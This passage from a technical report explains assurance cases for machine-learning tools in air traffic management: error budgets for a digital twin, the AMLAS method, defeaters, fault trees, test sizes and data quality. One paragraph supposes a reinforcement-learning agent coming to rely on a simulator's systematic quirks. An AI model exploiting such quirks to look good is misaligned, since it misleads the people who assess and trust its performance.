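This is the triangle inequality, applied twice. Suppose the prediction is 0.2 nautical miles from the replay, the replay is 0.3 from the curated data, and the curated data are 0.1 from the truth. The prediction is then at most 0.6 nautical miles from the truth. (These numbers are invented.)

Suppose a fault in the recording system puts the curated position 3 nautical miles from the truth, while the other two distances stay the same. The prediction is still only 0.2 nautical miles from the replay, so the test of the predictor looks just as good. But the total error is now at least 2.5 nautical miles, because the two small distances can cancel at most 0.5 nautical miles of the large one, and it could be as much as 3.5. A team that reported only the last comparison would not know that the error had taken up half the separation minimum.

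The twin has a milder version of this problem. It places radar and clearance data on a grid of six-second steps. The replay and the predictor use the same grid, so comparing them can't reveal errors the grid introduces. Keane and colleagues therefore measure *d(r, c)* separately, by interpolating between the replayed positions and calculating how far the interpolated path is from the original radar points.

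The inequality also holds for average errors, provided that the team averages over the same flights and times at each layer. But if each of the three distances is within its limit 95% of the time, the team can only be sure that all three are within their limits at once at least 85% of the time, because the failures could all happen on different occasions.

Errors in the recorded data can also make it harder to work out which layer is at fault. For example, the recording system logs the "descend when ready" clearance as "descend now". The replayed aircraft follows the radar track and is in the right place, but the simulated aircraft follows the logged clearance and descends too early. The prediction then differs from the replay, even though the predictor applied the logged clearance correctly. Keane and colleagues therefore propose checks on the predictor's inputs as well as on positions.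 One of these would detect that the twin treats an instruction to fly at a given speed or faster as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

The team has not published a position error for every layer, so a reader cannot yet add up the errors. The error between the curated data and the aircraft's true positions will be the hardest to obtain, because the radar tracker only estimates those positions.

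### What a safety case would add

Even a complete set of errors would support only the claim that the twin is accurate. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim even that much, and they leave safety aside because people use the twin for research and training, not to control real aircraft. For operational use they would expect tighter thresholds and several additions:

- The team would search for failure modes, meaning the particular circumstances in which the twin goes wrong, and describe them.
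- It could report the Value at Risk instead of the mean error. This is the error that the predictor stays within in a chosen proportion of cases, such as 99.9%. A mean error of 100 feet can hide one prediction in a thousand that is wrong by 2,000 feet.
- It would use the risk tables in EASA's detailed specifications to relate the evidence to the severity and likelihood of harm.
- It would carry out safety envelope testing, which pushes a system towards the edges of its operating conditions to find where its performance becomes unacceptable.

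Pepper and colleagues would also want a safety evaluation to cover radio failures, aircraft entering airspace without permission, and unlikely but possible climb rates and response delays.

An agent and a twin may also behave differently together than their separate cases suggest. For example, if simulated crews always begin a turn a few seconds too soon, an agent that learns by trial and error could come to rely on the early turns, even though neither the agent's code nor the twin's average error looks alarming. Keane and colleagues assume that they can assure the twin separately, but acknowledge that an operational agent and its twin might need a joint case.

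Other properties need their own goals. TEA Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* sketches a case for an imagined trial in which a Bluebird agent recommends clearances to a controller who can reject them. The case's goal is that controllers, engineers and regulators can each understand the agent's behaviour as well as their job requires. The suggested strategies cover the agent's learned priorities, the controller's workload, monitoring during the trial, and who has the authority to stop it. The case study also raises a difficulty for this goal, since explanations alone would rarely reveal consistent errors caused by developers giving the agent the wrong priorities in training.

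The missing thresholds in the Bluebird case have a simple cause. Nobody can say how much error is too much without first saying what harm the error could do. A method from the University of York begins with that question. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out how to build the machine-learning part of a safety case. It has six stages:

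1. Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole system and identify those that the learned component has to help meet.
2. They turn these into requirements on the model, such as a limit on how often it may make a particular kind of error.
3. They show that the data are suitable for meeting those requirements.
4. They train the model and justify the choices they made.
5. They verify the trained model against the requirements.
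6. They integrate it into the system and check that it still meets them there.

At each stage the team also fills in a template for the corresponding part of the argument. Much of this resembles EASA's learning assurance, but it differs from the Bluebird case at the start. Suppose a hazard analysis finds that a controller might clear a 737 through an occupied level because the display showed it descending faster than it really would. An AMLAS team would work out how often the display could mislead the controller in this way and still be acceptably safe, and derive from that how often the predictor may overestimate a descent by, say, 500 feet or more. Underestimates might get a looser limit. This gives the threshold a rationale that a regulator can dispute.

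AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so it can't correct a poor hazard analysis. It also concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before use, so it suits a trajectory predictor better than an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Its developers name healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace among its applications, but there seems to be no published example in air traffic management. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* says the method "provides assurance" that a system will perform safely and as expected. This claim is too strong, because a team can complete all six stages and find that its model isn't good enough, a result that any useful method must allow.

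### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all fourteen people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and treated the work largely as paperwork. Haddon-Cave also criticised the form of the argument. He warned that if the top-level claim already declares the aircraft acceptably safe, the people building the case may simply look for material to support it.

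Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made this criticism more generally. She argues that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe whatever supports one's existing view. She would rather have them look for ways the system could cause an accident. Engineers using her hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), do this by identifying which actions, or failures to act, could put a system into a dangerous state.

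A hazard analysis can be used to decide what an assurance case must cover. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) uses STPA this way, although its system shortlists job applicants and the harms are ethical. Doing the hazard analysis first gives the people writing the case a list of unwelcome questions that they didn't choose for their own convenience.

Leveson's criticism applies to part of the Bluebird case. Because the 737 branch has no threshold, Keane and colleagues start by judging whether the real and simulated distributions look alike, and whether a new version of their model improves on the old one. The people who built the model are badly placed to make the visual judgement. Comparing versions is more objective, but an improved model may still not be good enough.

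Defenders of assurance cases reply that authors should record their doubts inside the argument. Such a doubt, called a "defeater", is a reason why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. The 2021 version of GSN added a notation for defeaters. A defeater can challenge any element of the tree, including an assumption or a strategy, according to fortiss, a German research institute that publishes a machine-readable version of the notation. Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes the search for defeaters central to the work. Authors have to answer each one with further argument or evidence, change the claim, or leave the doubt in the case and explain why they can accept it.

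The evidence for P7 shows how this might work. Pepper and colleagues tested the mean predictions on traffic from the week beginning 1 July 2019, and the predictor's training data come from July to September 2019. A sceptic could therefore attach to the evidence the defeater that some of the test flights were also used to train the model. The defeater fails if the team can show that it kept those flights out of training. Otherwise, the team should repeat the test on another week. Another defeater, that crews may descend differently in winter, would remain in either case, and the team would have to test winter flights or restrict the claim to summer.

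Keane and colleagues describe seven TEA elements, none of which is a defeater. They discuss serious doubts, such as whether the twin can have a case separate from its agents, but they do so in the text at the end of the paper, so a reader who saw only the tree would miss them. Adding these doubts to the tree would be an easy improvement.

Defeaters do not fully remove the bias, since the authors might record only the doubts they can answer, so people with no stake in the result need to add their own. Keane and colleagues planned a workshop for March 2026 at which regulators, government bodies and specialists in validating digital twins would comment on the case. The team does not appear to have published the outcome, so it is unclear what objections participants raised or whether the case changed in response. The Turing Institute has meanwhile taken on related work. In May, Digital Catapult's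 *UK Digital Twin Centre convenes leading universities to accelerate digital twin innovation* (2026) announced Project DARTER, an 11-month study of how to keep the evidence for a digital twin up to date while the twin runs on live data. Air traffic control is one of the study's applications.

### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator who has read the claims, the evidence and the defeaters still has to decide whether to believe the conclusion. Some researchers would do this by assigning a probability to each claim at the bottom of the tree and combining these to get a probability for the goal.

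Multiplying the probabilities of individual claims can make an assurance case look weaker just because it sets out more of what it relies on. Suppose a goal depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If a more careful team breaks the same argument into twenty independent claims and gives each 95%, the probability falls to about 36%.

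The claims are unlikely to be independent anyway. P7 and P8 both rely on the same radar recordings, so a fault in the recordings could undermine both. If nobody knows how twenty such claims are related, the probability that they are all true could be anything from zero to 95%. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for this kind of calculation in 2017. They found that the methods could give implausible results, and that the methods' proponents had mostly supported them with illustrative examples instead of experiments or historical data. They advised against relying on such numbers to approve a critical system until somebody had validated the methods properly.

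Probabilities may still help with a smaller question, which is how much a piece of evidence should change a reader's mind. One measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose 95% of good predictors and 60% of bad ones would produce descents that look realistic on a graph. The ratio is about 1.6, so the graph is weak evidence. If 90% of good predictors and 10% of bad ones would pass a test on winter flights from another year, the ratio is 9. These percentages are guesses, and two experts might guess differently. But the winter test is much stronger evidence over a wide range of guesses, which is enough for a team to decide what to do next. Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities in roughly this supporting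 role. In Assurance 2.0, the main test is whether each step of the argument holds and whether anyone can still produce a defeater that would overturn it.

A percentage for a whole assurance case also means something different from a percentage in a test report. If a developer reports that 97% of descents were within 500 feet, a regulator can repeat the test and count how many were. The regulator can't check a developer's 97% confidence in an assurance case this way, because there is only one case.

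## How a safety objective becomes a numerical requirement on a model

To turn a possible harm into a limit on a model's errors, engineers decide how often the harm may happen, work out which failures would have to combine to cause it, and give each failure a share of the allowance. The model's share becomes its requirement. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions, especially that the failures happen independently.

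### From hazard to safety objective

EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) set out the first steps for European providers. A provider begins by identifying hazards, meaning conditions or events that could lead to an accident. For a conflict detector, one hazard is that two aircraft are on course to pass too close together and the controller's display shows no warning. The provider then works out the worst credible effect, allowing for anything that could still prevent a collision, and places it in one of five severity classes. The class helps determine the safety objective, which is the highest acceptable frequency or probability of the hazard. The provider then chooses defences that will meet the objective and turns them into safety requirements on equipment, procedures and people.

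The 2001 document put a number only on the most severe class. EUROCONTROL's *Draft Advisory Material for the Establishment of a Risk Classification Scheme* (2008) proposed limits for four of the five:

| Severity class | Example of the effect | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1: accident | Two aircraft collide in the air | 10⁻⁸ |
| 2: serious incident | Aircraft come within half the separation minimum, and neither the crews nor the controllers fully control the situation | 10⁻⁵ |
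| 3: major incident | Aircraft come equally close, but crews or controllers have the situation under control | 10⁻⁴ |
| 4: significant incident | Aircraft lose a little separation under full control, or the controller's workload rises | 10⁻² |
| 5: no immediate effect | None | No limit |

The 2001 document sets a limit of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or about one in 65 million hours. The limit covers accidents to which ATM contributes directly, meaning that they would not have happened without some event in ATM. It applies to commercial flights across the member states of the European Civil Aviation Conference, and includes collisions on the ground and flights into terrain as well as mid-air collisions. EUROCONTROL also gives it as 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, so two targets can be compared only if they use the same unit. SKYbrary's *Quantitative Safety Levels* (2024) still lists this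 limit as the overall European target.

EUROCONTROL wrote the 2008 limits as advice for designing the 2020 system, and considered the incident data too uncertain to make any of them binding except the one for accidents. EU law at the time contained no such numbers because legislators did not consider them mature enough. Regulation 2017/373 now leaves providers to choose and justify their own safety criteria.

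The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has targets for a narrower risk, that of collision in reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM) airspace, where aircraft at high levels may fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000. The targets are 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour from all causes, and 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ from aircraft failing to hold their height accurately. MIDRMA's *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026), from the agency that monitors this airspace in the Middle East, estimates the region's risk from all causes at 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than a fifth of the target. However, several states send in few reports of aircraft straying from their assigned levels. MIDRMA warns that this lowers confidence in the estimate, which may be low partly because incidents went unreported.

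None of these targets applies directly to a single tool. EUROCONTROL says explicitly that the overall limit is not a limit for an individual change, and that the provider has to calculate one. Suppose a provider gives the hazard of the missing warning 1% of the 2001 target, or 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ accidents per flight hour. If one missing warning in a thousand would end in an accident, the hazard may occur 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour, which is about once in 6.5 million hours. That is the safety objective. Both the 1% and the one in a thousand are invented here, and a real provider would have to defend its own figures with incident records or expert judgement. (Where experts have to estimate a risk, the 2008 advice recommends asking as many of them as possible.)

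### Why a learned model needs a failure probability as well

The next step is usually a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the failures that could cause it. An "or" gate means any one of several failures is enough to cause the event above it, and an "and" gate means they all have to happen. Engineers either put probabilities on the failures at the bottom and calculate the probability of the event at the top, or start with a limit at the top and divide it among the parts.

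This works well for a radio, whose parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out, and a program with a wrong sign in one formula fails whenever the inputs make that formula matter and works the rest of the time. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation software standards therefore deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead set a level of rigour for development. The usual fault trees for aircraft leave out errors in conventional software.

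A trained model's errors are just as repeatable, so it might seem to belong under the same rule. But its developers expect some errors to remain even if they do everything right. They can't list these in advance, but they can estimate how often the model will meet an input that it gets wrong. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on an input *x*. Pai defines the model's failure probability as

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \,:\, f(x)\ \text{is wrong}} P(x),$$

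where *P*(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs in service. All the randomness is in the traffic. If a model always misjudges 737 descents in one kind of wind, and these make up 1 encounter in 5,000, its failure probability is at least 1 in 5,000. The number describes the model and its traffic together, so it can change when an airline changes its fleet, even if nobody touches the model.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. They argue that repeatable faults add to a system's failure rate whether or not anyone counts them, and that a learned component is likely to have some left. In principle, ordinary software should also get a probability, because it has hidden faults too. But careful development can remove most of the faults from a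 short program, and the few that remain may never appear in a test, which leaves little data for an estimate. When a model gets 3% of its test cases wrong, by contrast, its developers already know about its failure rate.

The probability does not replace rigorous development. A mistake in the code that converts metres to feet could ruin every prediction of an excellent model. Pai expects regulators to require both the probability and rigorous development for learned components on aircraft, but finds that EASA's concept paper does not explain how to derive a valid performance requirement from a safety objective.

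### From an aircraft objective to a single image

Pai's example is an aircraft braking system, which is not part of ATM. The system warns pilots taxiing towards a No Entry sign. A camera on the aircraft supplies images, a neural network checks each one for the sign, and a simple rule counts the detections to determine whether to confirm the sign. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the warning.

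Pilots are supposed to see the sign without help, so losing the warning has only a minor effect on safety. American guidance for small aeroplanes allows a failure of that severity with a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. In an earlier study of the same system, engineers used a fault tree to divide this allowance and gave the learned component 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for failing to confirm a sign. They then halved that figure because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average four-hour flight. Pai keeps the resulting limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and states it per taxi operation, although dividing by the number of signs more naturally gives a limit per sign.

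The component has to decide on the basis of 12 images, a number set by the network's speed and the time available. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), and the camera has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and about 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for collecting the images.

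Pai's rule confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The component therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. Let *p* be the probability of a miss in one image. If the images are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

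This probability reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the formula then gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The network is therefore allowed to miss the sign in one image out of ten, although the component may miss only one sign in 5,000. The earlier study used a Poisson distribution and accepted a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of 5 detections, but the binomial formula gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for those figures, twice the limit.

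Pai also calculates how many test images would be enough to trust the measured miss rate. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one, whatever the distribution of the data:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true rates, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of a larger gap. With *ε* = 0.012, half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, and *δ* = 0.001, the measurement requires 26,393 independent images. Pai notes that this figure is pessimistic and that methods with stronger assumptions would need fewer images.

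The method covers only one kind of error. Pai assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in view looks like the sign, and leaves out false alarms. A lower threshold would make a worse network acceptable but would also confirm more signs that aren't there, so a complete set of requirements would need to limit both kinds of error.

### Whether the images fail independently

Twelve images taken over 1.2 seconds of taxiing are nearly identical. If low sun hides the sign in the first image, it probably hides the sign in the next eleven. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the requirements are still valid because the binomial formula is used only to set them, and developers must then verify them on realistic, correlated data.

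This defence works only if developers verify the right requirement. Suppose one sign in a hundred faces into low sun, and the network misses it in 90% of images but misses other signs in only 9.2%. The average miss rate per image is then about 10%, as required. But the component misses almost every sign in low sun, which is nearly one sign in a hundred overall, or about 50 times the limit. If the network always missed a sign in either all of its images or none, the component could miss one sign in ten and still meet the requirement for single images.

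Pai's first requirement is about whole signs, and developers would find the problem if they tested it on real sequences of images. The limit for single images is useful for rejecting poor networks early because it is quick to test, but meeting that limit is not enough to establish that the component meets its safety objective. Developers of a conflict detector would have the same problem if they required three warnings in five radar updates, because a detector that gets a 737's descent rate wrong in one update will probably get it wrong in all five.

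### A limit for a conflict-warning tool

The numbers in this example are invented. An encounter is a situation in which two aircraft will lose separation unless somebody acts. A learned tool and a separate alert based on simple rules both warn the controller of encounters, and the controller also watches the radar. The provider has decided that the probability that all three miss the same encounter must be at most 10⁻⁷. If an encounter arises every ten flight hours, that is 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. The controller misses 1 encounter in 100, and the separate alert misses 1 in 10.

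All three have to fail, so the fault tree has an "and" gate. Write *T*, *C* and *A* for misses by the tool, the controller and the separate alert. The general rule is

$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(T) \times P(C \mid T) \times P(A \mid T, C),$$

where *P*(*C* | *T*) is the probability that the controller misses an encounter that the tool has missed, and *P*(*A* | *T*, *C*) is the probability that the alert misses one that both have missed. If the failures are independent, these are just the ordinary miss rates, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The tool may then miss 10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴ of encounters, or 1 in 10,000.

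But controllers who have worked with a good tool for months may look less carefully where it shows no warning. Suppose they miss 1 in 10 of the encounters that the tool misses. The limit for the tool then becomes 10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This change could easily go unnoticed in a study of the controllers' overall performance, because the tool misses so few encounters that the controllers' average miss rate would stay at about 1 in 100.

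Failures can coincide even when controllers are not complacent. When one aircraft unexpectedly speeds up its descent, the encounter is hard for both the tool and the controller. The separate alert may use the same radar feed as the tool, or even the same trajectory predictor, so one fault could silence both. If the alert missed half the encounters that both the tool and a controller who relied on it had missed, the tool's limit would be 1 in 500,000.

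The requirement also has to define a miss. A warning that arrives ten seconds before two aircraft lose separation is of little use, so the provider might count any warning with less than two minutes' notice as a miss. The requirement needs a limit on false alarms as well, because a tool could otherwise avoid every miss by warning about every pair of aircraft.

### How many encounters a test needs

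Suppose the tool's true miss rate is *p*. The probability that it gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Developers want to run enough encounters that a tool with a miss rate at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If the tool passes, they can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below *p*. This rule gives the following test sizes for the invented tool:

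| Assumption about the other safeguards | Limit for the tool | Encounters needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| The controller misses 1 in 10 of the tool's misses | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| The controller does so, and the alert misses half of what remains | 1 in 500,000 | About 1,500,000 |

Without a fault tree, the provider would have to test all three safeguards together against the limit of 10⁻⁷, which would take about 30 million encounters. Assuming that the safeguards fail independently reduces the test a thousandfold. Because the reduction depends on this assumption, the provider should support it with at least as much evidence as the tool's miss rate. For the braking alert in Pai's example, the same rule would require about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss.

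A test that allows no misses can fail a good tool. A tool that misses 1 encounter in 20,000 has half the miss rate the looser limit allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. Developers can allow for some misses by planning a larger test, with about 47,000 encounters for at most one miss or 63,000 for at most two. They have to choose the size beforehand, because adding encounters until the result is good enough lowers the confidence below 95%. If they retrain the tool on the encounters it missed and run the same test again, the second result provides very little evidence of how the tool will perform on new traffic.

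Kläs and colleagues work through a larger test, for a car component that recognises stop signs. The component may miss at most 0.2% of signs, and they ask for 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, it passes if it misses fewer than 149. The measured miss rate has to be below 0.15% to support the claim that the true rate is at most 0.2%.

They also consider what happens when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, for example by crossing from Germany into France. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside those conditions, so they assume that the component always fails there. If *q* is the proportion of inputs outside the design conditions and *p* is the miss rate within them, the overall miss rate is at most

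$$p(1-q) + q.$$

With *q* = 0.05%, the limit the car has to meet in the test falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%. The effect on a conflict detector could be much larger. If 1 encounter in 20,000 falls outside the operational design domain, these encounters use up half of a limit of 1 in 10,000, and the test has to double in size to about 60,000 encounters. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, their rate is five times the limit, so no test could show compliance. The provider would then have to detect such encounters in service and warn the controller that the tool isn't covering them.

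### Why correlated traffic counts for less

All these test sizes assume that encounters are independent, but those in a month of radar recordings are not. Encounters on the same day share the weather, the runways in use and often the crews. The same two scheduled flights may cross at the same place every morning. Splitting one encounter into twenty predictions, six seconds apart, adds almost no evidence about how often the tool misses an encounter.

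Survey statisticians have a formula for the size of an independent sample that would be worth as much as a correlated one. For *n* encounters in groups of *m*, with a correlation *ρ* between the results within a group,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose a team has recorded 100 encounters a day for 300 days, and the correlation within a day is 0.05. Its 30,000 encounters are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones. With no misses, they support a limit of about 1 in 1,700, far short of 1 in 10,000. Recording more encounters on the same days would not help much, because at this correlation 300 days can never be equivalent to more than 6,000 independent encounters. To reach 1 in 10,000 at 100 encounters a day, the team would need nearly five years of recordings. The formula is only a rough guide for events as rare as these, and the correlation is difficult to estimate when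 the tool has missed nothing.

If the tool fails only in a wind that occurs on 1 day in 500, there is a 55% chance that 300 days of recordings contain no such day. In that case, the team could collect a million encounters from those recordings and still learn nothing about the failure. It would do better to choose days from different seasons and report results by day, sector and aircraft type, so that a regulator can see how many different conditions the test covered.

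### What earlier evidence and simulation can add

Developers usually have some earlier evidence, such as a test that a previous version of the tool passed. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with new results. In the simplest calculation, each earlier encounter without a miss reduces the number of new ones needed by one. If the previous version handled 20,000 encounters without a miss, the new version would need only 10,000 more to support the limit of 1 in 10,000.

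This gives the earlier evidence full credit, which is seldom justified. Retraining may have fixed some errors and introduced others. The developers could count each old encounter as half a new one and run 20,000 more, but a regulator would be right to ask them to justify that fraction. Running both versions on the same encounters would help, since any encounter that only the new version misses is a reason to give the old results less credit. Earlier evidence also can't cover conditions that neither test included.

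Simulation is most useful for encounters that are rare in recorded traffic. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves two aircraft that are both descending in strong wind. A sample of 30,000 recorded encounters would contain about 30 of them, while a simulator can produce 30,000. If the tool misses 1 in 100 of these, they add 10⁻⁵ to its overall miss rate, which is the whole of the tighter limit. In general, developers can divide encounters into types and add up the results:

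$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k,$$

where *wₖ* is the proportion of real encounters that belong to type *k*, and *pₖ* is the tool's miss rate for that type. Simulation can supply the miss rates, but the proportions have to come from real traffic.

The miss rates are also only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulator moves its aircraft with the same trajectory predictor that the tool uses, the tool will look better than it is, because the simulated aircraft will do what the tool predicts. Running more simulations does not correct this. Suppose crews in 1 real encounter in 50,000 do something that simulated crews never do, and the tool misses all of these encounters. Its miss rate from this cause alone is 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the tighter limit, yet it could still complete a million simulated encounters without a miss.

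## Evidence about the data

A test on 30,000 recorded encounters can support a limit of 1 in 10,000 only if the recordings are correct and resemble the traffic the tool will meet in service. In the Bluebird case, property claims P1 to P4 cover the recorded data and the twin's use of them.

### The twin's inputs

NATS has kept near-continuous records since 2016, and they now cover more than 20 million flights. Pepper and colleagues describe where the twin's inputs come from. The last column of this table lists some ways each input could be wrong.

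| Input | Source | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks | ARTAS, a EUROCONTROL tracker that merges several radars with the positions that aircraft broadcast | Updates go missing, or two aircraft end up under one callsign |
| Flight plans | NATS's en route control system | The aircraft flies a different route from the one the airline filed |
| Clearances and coordinations | The same control system | The controller enters a clearance late, or the system fills in a default |
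| Sectors and waypoints | The UK's official aeronautical publication and NATS's internal systems | The twin loads a version from the wrong date |
| Weather | Met Office forecasts every three hours, and hourly ERA5 data for past flights | The forecast is wrong, or the wind changes between grid points |

ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which combines observations with a numerical model. It is usually closer to the real wind than a forecast, so it suits working out what an aircraft was doing in 2019. Pepper and colleagues used ERA5 winds to test their mean predictions, but a controller has only the forecast, so the predictor probably received better weather data in the test than it would in a control room.

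Keane and colleagues expect most of the inputs to come from ATM systems that already have some form of assurance, which they think justifies limited confidence in the data's integrity. Even with that assurance, the records may still be incomplete or unusable for the twin. Controllers log a clearance to update the system and inform their colleagues, and a record good enough for that may be too vague to train a model.

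### Whether the team has the right data

Under P1, the team has to show that the data are relevant, complete, detailed enough and recent enough. It needs separate evidence for the radar, clearance and weather data.

Relevance means the data come from the conditions in which the twin is meant to work. The team removes radar data from outside en route airspace and does not want to use data from emergency, military or police flights. Completeness covers the kinds of data as well as the amount. A radar track is of little use without the matching clearances, because nobody could tell whether the crew of a 737 chose to level off at flight level 280 or a controller instructed them to.

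Resolution is the level of detail in the data. If radar updates stop for a minute while a 737 is flying at 450 knots, its track has a gap of 7.5 nautical miles. If the crew start their descent during the gap, the team can't measure the delay between the clearance and the descent.

Timeliness means that the data suit the period in which people will use the model. The archive is still growing, but the predictor's training data cover only July to September 2019. To check whether crews still descend in the same way, the team could compare the 2019 descents with those from a recent summer, using the statistical distances it already uses to compare simulated and real flights.

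The size of the archive is a poor guide to the amount of evidence for any one claim. *Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data* (2023), which describes the method behind the twin's simulated climbs, used 707,236 flights by 26 types of aircraft, an average of about 27,000 per type. The less common types must have had fewer. A claim about one type, flown by one airline in strong winds, might rest on only a few dozen flights.

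### Whether the data are right

Under P2, the team has to show that the values are correct and usable. Validity means each value has the expected format and is within the expected range. Uniqueness means no two flights share an identifier and no flight appears twice. Consistency means values that should agree do, such as an aircraft's measured flight level and the one the pipeline calculates.

Keane and colleagues use shared callsigns as an example of data that need untangling, not deleting. Suppose the pipeline files two aircraft, 60 nautical miles apart, under the same callsign. The combined track appears to jump between them at tens of thousands of knots. An automatic filter would reject these speeds as impossible and might delete both flights, although every radar report was correct. One way to separate the tracks is to use the transponder address, which is different for each aircraft.

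Cleaning can also remove real behaviour. EASA's *Concept Paper* describes how EUROCONTROL prepared the data for its model of climb and descent rates. The engineers removed "yo-yo" flights, which climb and descend several times, because these reduced the quality of the model. Such flights still occur, so an assurance case would have to exclude them from the model's domain or include separate tests on them. The engineers also report removing all climb rates above 1,000 feet per minute as probably unrealistic, and losing about 0.1% of 400 million samples. Airliners routinely climb faster than that, so the filter would have removed far more data. The stated limit is probably a misprint, and a regulator would have to look at the code to find the limit the engineers applied.

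"Descend when ready" clearances that the system logs as "descend now" are harder to find, because "descend now" is a valid entry. Listening to the radio recordings would settle each case, but Keane and colleagues consider this infeasible for so many flights, so they relabel clearances by the delay seen on radar.

This correction could hide slow responses. If the team relabels every "descend now" where the crew waited more than 60 seconds (an invented threshold), a crew that was told to descend at once but took 90 seconds will be recorded as free to wait. The corrected data will then contain no crew that takes more than 60 seconds to obey "descend now", so a simulator fitted to those data will not produce one either. A safety case needs to include these slow responses, because a controller may be relying on the descent to keep two aircraft apart. The correction also leaves the wrong label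 on crews who had permission to wait but descended immediately.

The team could measure both errors by listening to a random sample of clearances. If all 300 clearances in a sample had the right label, the team could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 labels are wrong. It would make sense to listen to extra recordings with delays near the threshold, where most mistakes are likely to be.

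### Writing down the operational design domain

EASA distinguishes between the operational domain of a whole system and the operational design domain of the machine-learning component inside it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes describing both with a list of parameters. Each parameter has an allowed range and, where relevant, a distribution of how often different values occur. Typical parameters are the weather, the aircraft's altitude and speed, and the health of the system, such as whether a sensor has failed.

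For the predictor of 737 descents, the list might include 737-800s between flight levels 195 and 410, descending at 500 feet per minute or more, in winds up to 120 knots, with radar data no more than 12 seconds old. It should also name the clearances the predictor can handle. Some limits depend on others. A 737 has a narrower range of safe speeds at flight level 400 than at 200, so the speed limits in the domain should vary with level.

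Kaakai and colleagues illustrate their method with a component used during take-off. Its specification covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Because there are too few data from take-offs below sea level, they restrict the model to sea level and above. The system then needs another way to handle lower airports. They also point out that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the component was meant for those aircraft, the specification was wrong, and the upper speed limit should rise to, say, Mach 0.5.

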